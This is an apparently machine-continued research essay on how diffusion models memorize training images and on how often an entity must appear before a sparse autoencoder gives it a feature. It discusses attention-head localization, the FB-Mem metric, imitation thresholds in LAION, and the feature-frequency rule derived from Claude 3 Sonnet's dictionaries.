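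The newest argument for locality concerns attention heads, which compute separate attention weights in parallel within a layer. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, scored each head by how much its attention pattern changes when an empty prompt replaces the real one. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they weakened the three highest-scoring heads in each of the first four cross-attention layers, or 12 of the model's 128 heads. The average SSCD similarity to the training images fell from 0.51 to 0.16, while the CLIP match with the prompt fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Doing the same in the 12 later layers reduced copying less and harmed the match with the prompt more.

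In the first four layers, the selected heads contain 77% of the neurons that NeMo finds. Three of eight heads chosen at random would contain about 38%, so the two methods largely locate the caption's effect in the same place. But Lian and colleagues tested their method only with captions and did not search for other encodings that might restore the images. Their results support a local trigger but do not establish where the image is stored.

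The same problem affects the removal tests for concepts. Suppressing the features for Buzz Lightyear might stop prompts with his name from producing him while leaving the network able to draw him. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied two established concept-removal methods to memorized images, and their search still recovered 98% of the images after ESD and 97% after Concept Ablation. A similar search after suppressing Buzz's features would be a much stricter test than prompting with his name again. It would need its own control, such as an obscure toy that the model had never learned to draw.

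### Copying part of an image

A model may copy a person exactly but generate a new background, or copy a background and put a new product in front of it. Scores for whole images often miss this partial copying. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FB-Mem, a measure that separates the main subject from its surroundings. It compares the generated picture with a training image using MS-SSIM, which measures similarity in brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. If the whole pictures are similar enough, FB-Mem classifies the result as an exact copy. Otherwise, it compares the foregrounds and then the backgrounds.

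Di and colleagues applied FB-Mem to images generated from the 500 prompts, before and after applying several methods for reducing memorisation. Most of the methods, including NeMo and Wanda, eliminated over 90% of exact copies, but many copied foregrounds remained. NeMo therefore works less well than its success at preventing exact copies suggests, even with the original captions.

They also found that one prompt can lead to copies of several training images. Among 20 pictures generated per prompt, some prompts produced matches to as many as 17 different training images. Many of the prompts belong to groups about similar products, such as a brand of flooring, so part of this may reflect training images that look alike. Di and colleagues used the groups to improve NeMo. Whenever a prompt from a group came up, they switched off the neurons found for all the prompts in that group. This raised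 the average score from 0.74 to 0.83, on a scale where 2 means every picture went from an exact copy to no copy.

FB-Mem uses MS-SSIM, which compares images position by position, so it could miss a copied figure that the model had moved or enlarged. It also checks against only 498 known images, and a generated picture could copy an image outside that set. For "The Scream", FB-Mem would have the same difficulty as the pixel distance, because any accurate drawing of the painting would count as a copy.

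The dispute over NeMo concerns where memorization is located in the network, but other researchers look for the copied area within the picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, found that attention from copied patches to the prompt's final token is unusually strong at the last denoising step. *JaRS* (2026) describes another way to find the copied area and reports that applying an existing remedy only to that area reduced the copy rate from 20.5% to 9.0%, with much less change to the rest of the picture.

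Newer models seem to copy less. Lian and colleagues found that only 32 of the 500 prompts produced even a loose match (SSCD above 0.3) in Stable Diffusion 3. But those prompts were compiled for an older model, and Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorised other images that nobody has looked for.

### A painting's feature and a stored photograph

Neuron 221 suggests what a feature for "The Scream" might do. The feature is a direction of 1,280 numbers, while a finished picture has 786,432 color values. If Goodfire added that direction to every patch, as Surkov and colleagues do, the feature alone can't specify where the figure, the railing and the sky go, so the rest of the network must supply the arrangement. That arrangement could come from general knowledge of the painting or from one memorized photograph.

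Researchers could apply the method of Nasr and colleagues here by leaving the prompt empty, switching on the feature and generating 500 pictures from different noise. If the same reflection or strip of frame kept returning, the model would be copying a photograph rather than producing its own versions, which would vary in crop, color and brushwork. Goodfire's three pictures per feature are too few for this test, and nobody outside Stability AI, which developed SDXL, can check a suspected copy against the full training set.

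Memorization is harder to identify in logos, because a correct drawing of a flat logo is almost the same as every clean image of it. For the Bitcoin logo, learning the design and memorizing an image may be nearly the same. A feature for Buzz Lightyear is easier to interpret because he appears in many poses. If the feature produced him in new poses, that would be good evidence that the model had learned the character rather than copied a single picture.

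A memorized image may have no identifiable feature of its own. If only one caption triggers a photograph of a floor, an SAE would probably represent it with general features for wood, rooms and furniture, as in the template copies that involve 50 or more neurons. Generating many pictures from the captions of duplicated images is therefore a much better way to find copied images than searching a dictionary's labels.

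## How often something must appear before it gets a feature

Goodfire suggests that SDXL may have features for "The Scream" and the Bitcoin logo because both were common in its training data or because both are distinctive. Three different datasets affect whether an entity gets a feature, and an entity that is common in one may be rare in the others. A list of features may therefore be an unreliable guide to what was in SDXL's training data, which Stability AI hasn't published.

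### Three datasets

| Dataset | One example in it | Likely result if the entity is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The image generator's | A picture with its caption | The generator can't draw the entity |
| The text encoder's | A caption with its picture (CLIP) or a passage of text (T5) | The name means little to the generator |
| The SAE's | The activation at one patch of one picture | The entity has no feature, however well the generator draws it |

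The SAE's dataset is the easiest to overlook. It comes from running prompts through the generator, so the number of patches that an entity contributes to it is

n = P × q × r × a

Here P is the number of prompts, q is the share of prompts that name or suggest the entity, r is the share of those prompts for which the generator draws it, and a is the average number of patches it fills. The generator's training data mainly affect r, which can't exceed 1. Once SDXL draws "The Scream" reliably, another million pictures of the painting in its training data would barely increase n.

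The exception is an entity so common that it appears in images even when the prompt doesn't name it, as when Stable Diffusion drew Donald Trump for "President of the US". A higher frequency in the generator's data then raises q, which gives the SAE more examples of the entity.

### Frequency and features in a language model

The best measurement of how frequency affects features comes from a language model. In 2024, Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check which concepts had features, its researchers gave the model a short phrase for each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

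To study frequency, the researchers used chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a feature, and those it rarely mentioned did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below

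f = 1/L

where L is the number of live features. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's features were live, so its threshold was roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by L, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. By this rule, something mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

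A simple model explains the rule. If each concept needs its own feature, and each occurrence of a concept without one adds the same amount to the SAE's error, the SAE does best by using its L features for the L most common concepts. If concepts follow Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies fairly well, the nth most common concept is about 1/n as common as the first. The rarest concept with a feature would be about 1/L as common as the most common concept.

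The SAEs' training text was very similar to Sonnet's, so the experiment can't show whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in Sonnet's matters. In the simple model, its frequency in the SAE's text matters. The test for having a feature was also lenient. A feature explained as mid-20th-century physicists, with Feynman as the main example, would barely have counted as a feature for Feynman, although it isn't specific enough to be dedicated to him.

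Even the largest dictionary lacked features for many things the model can name. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had a feature. The activations may still represent the others through combinations of broader features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for New York State would together specify New York City.

### How many pictures a generator needs

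Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for an image generator's SAE. There are estimates, though, of how many training pictures a generator needs before it can draw a person or imitate an artist. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, call this number the imitation threshold. The ideal experiment would train a new generator for each possible number of pictures, which would cost millions of dollars. They instead compared people and artists who already differ in how often they appear in LAION, the public collection of web images behind Stable Diffusion. The method has four steps:

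1. Search LAION's captions for a name, and download up to 100,000 of the matching images.
2. Count the images that really show the person or style, by comparing them with up to ten reference pictures. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a name did.
3. Generate 1,000 pictures for the name, using five prompts, and measure how similar they are to the training images from step 2.
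4. Sort the names by their counts, and find the count at which similarity first jumps.

They applied this to 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical artists and 400 modern artists. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth model and revised the method. The table gives the later estimates of the threshold, measured in number of training images.

| Model | Training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
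|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M (400 million images) | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION2B-en (2.3 billion) | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION2B-en | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B (5.85 billion) | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The threshold number of images for celebrities is almost the same in the smallest and largest datasets, although it is one image in 640,000 in the smallest and one in 9.5 million in the largest. A generator therefore seems to need a certain number of images, regardless of their share of the data. The share does matter for an SAE, because concepts compete for places in its fixed-size dictionary.

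The estimates are rougher than they appear in the table. On random subsets of the celebrities, the threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 varied by about 85 images in either direction. For classical artists, the threshold rose from 112 images in the 2024 version of the paper to 304 in the 2025 version, after Verma and colleagues changed how they scored similarity and began averaging over subsets. But the order of magnitude seems sound. Human raters agreed with the threshold for 82.5% of 40 celebrities, and an art expert agreed with it for 95% of 20 styles. When the researchers further trained a generator on concepts it had never seen, it needed about 250 images of each.

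Counting by name also causes errors. LAION2B-en has only 172 images for "Thandiwe Newton", but Stable Diffusion draws her fairly well because another 12,177 have captions with "Thandie Newton". The text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same vector (similarity 0.96). The list of celebrities also misspells Cristiano Ronaldo as "Christiano Ronaldo" and counts only 980 images of him, presumably because most captions spell his name correctly.

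Some pictures of a person help the model more than others, although the method assumes they all help equally. Cacee Cobb, an American television personality, appears in 706 images but is alone in only six of them, and the model draws her badly. Politicians have about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may be why their thresholds are lower. Verma and colleagues tested only faces and styles, but a generator might need fewer pictures of "The Scream" than of a person, because most of them probably show only the painting and they all look alike. A flat logo might need fewer still.

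Stable Diffusion 2.1 has higher thresholds than 1.5, and a suspected cause is its different text encoder. If so, the encoder's training data partly determine how many pictures the generator needs. Another possible reason is that the developers of version 2.1 removed many duplicates before training, while the counts come from the full LAION-5B collection. The model would then have seen fewer pictures of each person than the counts suggest.

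If SDXL has similar thresholds, its ability to draw "The Scream" suggests that its training data contained at least a few hundred pictures of the painting, though the minimum could be somewhat lower. A few hundred pictures would still be a tiny fraction of a dataset of billions.

### Fifteen pictures of a painting

The SAE's side of the question needs only arithmetic. The 1.5 million prompts of Surkov and colleagues give 384 million patches. With k = 10 and 5,120 features, the average feature fires on

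384,000,000 × 10 / 5,120 = 750,000 patches

or one patch in 512. Now suppose that one prompt in 100,000 names a particular painting, and that the painting fills 60 of the 256 patches each time. The dataset then contains 15 pictures of it, with 900 patches in all. That is about 0.12% of what the average feature gets.

The average is too strict a standard because a few very common features can raise it a lot. It also depends on k. With k = 160, the average rises to 12 million patches, even though the number of pictures of the painting in the dataset hasn't changed. The 1/L rule is fairer. With 5,120 live features, a concept would have an even chance of getting a feature if it appeared in one patch in 5,120, or 75,000 patches. Even by this rule, the painting is more than 80 times too rare, and the dictionary would need about 427,000 live features to include it.

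The table shows how often prompts would have to name an entity to give it an even chance under this rule.

| Live features | Entity fills 60 patches | Entity fills all 256 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | One prompt in 1,200 | One prompt in 5,120 |
| 10,240 | One prompt in 2,400 | One prompt in 10,240 |
| 427,000 | One prompt in 100,000 | One prompt in 427,000 |

This applies a rule for words to images, where it may not fit as well. The 60 patches of one painting are neighbors in the same image, so they provide less information than 60 separate mentions of a name in text. But an SAE might learn from the patches more easily because they are so similar.

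Goodfire's dictionary has 10,240 features. Even if all of them were live and "The Scream" always filled the whole picture, about one prompt in 10,000 would have to be about the painting. That seems far too high for ordinary web captions, but the dictionary has a feature for the painting. Goodfire may have used prompts with much more art in them. The feature may also fire on many other pictures, in which case it isn't dedicated to the painting. Otherwise, some rare things may get features more easily than the rule predicts.

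### Why distinctive entities can be rarer

The rule treats every occurrence of every concept as equally valuable to the SAE, but training minimizes squared error, and some patches have much more error to remove than others. The benefit of a feature is roughly

benefit = n × g

where n is the number of patches on which it fires and g is the average error that it removes from each. It helps to measure error as a share of the patch's total variance, so that g can't exceed 1.

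Suppose that the least useful feature in the dictionary fires on 75,000 patches and removes 0.01 from each, a benefit of 750. (The values of g here are invented.) A feature for a painting with 900 patches would have to remove more than 0.83 from each to replace it. A feature for an ordinary-looking painting would fall short, because the other features already reconstruct most of the painting and leave little to remove. The SAE of Surkov and colleagues left only 26% of the variance at this block unexplained on average.

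A distinctive painting needs fewer patches. If the other features leave an error of 0.6 on its patches and its own feature would cut this to 0.1, then g is 0.5 and the number of patches needed falls from 75,000 to 1,500. That still takes 25 pictures instead of 15, but if the painting fills the whole picture, 15 pictures provide 3,840 patches and a benefit of 1,920, which is easily enough. Even a perfect feature can't remove more error than there is, so with five pictures of 60 patches each, the benefit could never exceed 300.

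The calculation assumes that one direction helps with all the painting's patches, although some show the sky and others the face. The assumption is plausible at down.2.1 because self-attention gives every patch information from the rest of the picture. If the patches had little in common, the painting would need several features, each with fewer examples.

Common things that vary a lot also take up features that could have gone to rarer things. An SAE can keep reducing its error on cats by adding a feature for another breed, pose or close-up. In a simulation with one very common concept that varied continuously, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct concepts, because most of the other features went to that one concept. A rare painting therefore gets a feature only if that feature would reduce the SAE's error more than, say, a tenth feature for cats' heads.

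### Different data, different dictionary

Experiments with GPT-2 small, an early language model, also show that an SAE's data matter. SAEs trained on the same model with different data had different features. The table gives the share of one SAE's features that have a close match in another, meaning a feature that points in nearly the same direction.

| Difference between the two SAEs | Features with a close match |
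|---|---|
| Random starting values | 55% to 83% |
| Number of active features (k) | 33% to 56% |
| Training text | 6% to 29% |

The lowest figure, 6%, comes from comparing a set of simple children's stories with a large collection of web text. Two broad collections gave only 29%. The random starting values mattered more in larger dictionaries. With one dataset, the share of matching features fell from 83% in dictionaries of 3,072 features to 55% in dictionaries of 12,288.

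Each SAE still reconstructed activations from the other datasets reasonably well, so two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations about equally well with largely different features.

If SAEs for image generators behave the same way, whether Buzz Lightyear gets a feature could depend on the training prompts. An SAE trained on the prompts of Midjourney users, who ask for Mickey Mouse and actors, could have many more features for characters than one trained on plain LAION-COCO captions, even if both used the same SDXL Turbo model.

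Random variation also makes a single dictionary weak evidence that a feature is missing. If an entity gets a feature in half of all training runs, one run will miss it half the time, but five runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

### Rare attributes in generated pictures

Vadakkeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, use SAEs to look for attributes that a generator can draw but seldom does. For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", they generate 5,000 pictures and train a Matryoshka SAE on activations from the bottleneck. They then give each of its 2,048 coarsest features a score:

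score = d × (1 − ν)

Here ν is the share of pictures on which the feature fires, and d is how much those pictures differ from the average picture, according to CLIP. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A high score means that the feature is both rare and distinctive. For SDXL, the high-scoring features for doctors include one for female doctors and one for doctors in framed portraits. For "a photo of an assistant", they include one for cats and dogs.

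The researchers first tested whether features that fire rarely represent rare things. In artificial data with known frequencies, the firing rates followed almost the same order as the true frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.991). But in SDXL, 62.5% of the top features for doctors had no recognizable meaning when the researchers ranked them only by how rarely they fired. With the combined score, this fell to 20%.

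A feature can also fire rarely because it represents a small part of something common. An ordinary SAE used by Vadakkeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues had separate features for the right and left eyes. Both scored as rare attributes, although almost every picture of a doctor shows two eyes. A low firing rate is therefore weak evidence that a feature's subject is rare, even in the pictures used to measure it.

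Two of their observations fit the pattern for entities. Some attributes, such as dark skin in pictures of doctors, had a feature when the coarse level had 2,048 features but not when it had 1,280, much as larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet included rarer concepts. Common attributes also tend to be spread over many features, while rare ones often get a single clear feature. They think this is because the activations for rare attributes vary less, though they inferred this from looking at the features and didn't measure the variation directly. The explanation would account for why "The Scream" has its own feature and a cat's head doesn't.

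However, their "rare" attributes are far more common than most entities, appearing on average in about 19% of SDXL's pictures for prompts that name an occupation. A painting that appears in one prompt per 100,000 is about 19,000 times rarer. The method works on a single prompt at a time, which makes such attributes common enough to learn. The same approach might help with entities, for example by training an SAE only on prompts about famous paintings, but the resulting dictionary would not show how common each painting is elsewhere.

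Vadakkeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues also define rarity by how often something appears in generated images rather than in the training data, and the two can differ a lot. LAION-5B has nearly equal numbers of male and female teachers, but generated pictures of teachers are heavily skewed towards one gender. If a generator distorts frequencies this much for something as common as a teacher, its SAE features can't reliably show how often something appeared in its training images.

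### From features to frequency and back

What a feature says about frequency depends on which dataset is in question and on whether the generator can draw the entity.

| Observation | The SAE's data | The generator's data |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated feature that produces the entity from an empty prompt | More than a few pictures, especially if the entity isn't distinctive | Probably at least a few hundred pictures |
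| A feature that fires on the entity but doesn't produce it | Probably more than a few pictures | Little evidence either way |
| No feature, but the generator draws the entity from its name | Too few pictures, or an entity that other features reconstruct well | Probably at least a few hundred pictures |
| No feature, and the generator can't draw the entity | Few or no real pictures of it, however often prompts name it | Probably rare, or its name is unfamiliar to the text encoder |

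The threshold of a few hundred pictures is only a guide, because generators occasionally copy an image that appeared once. It is also a minimum, so a feature doesn't show that its entity was frequent. An entity with 500 pictures and one with 500,000 could have equally good features. If a generator can draw an entity from its name, that is about as good evidence that the entity reached the minimum, and testing this doesn't require an SAE.

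A missing feature is even weaker evidence that an entity was rare. LAION2B-en has about 362,000 images of Donald Trump, about 900 times the threshold for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1. SDXL's training data probably contain many too, but Goodfire reports that named people get generic faces at down.2.1. It doesn't say whether it tried Trump. The search may also have missed the feature, since the usual ways of choosing features to inspect favor common ones.

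The presence of a feature is stronger evidence that an entity is common in the SAE's own data than its absence is that the entity is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 entities are common in the SAE's prompts, and that 30 of these have features, compared with 18 of the 900 rare ones. An entity with a feature then has a 63% chance of being common, up from 10% for a random entity. An entity without one still has a 7% chance, because most common entities lack a feature too.

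Researchers could measure how often an entity must appear to get a feature by using Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data are public. They could choose several hundred paintings, logos and characters that the model draws well and count how often each appears in LAION, as Verma and colleagues did for people. They could then train one group of SAEs on prompts that name every entity equally often, and another on prompts that name each in proportion to its LAION count. If entities that are common in LAION had more features in the first group, the generator's training data would affect features in some way beyond enabling the model to draw them. If those entities had more features only in the second group, their frequency in the SAE's training prompts would be enough to explain the difference.
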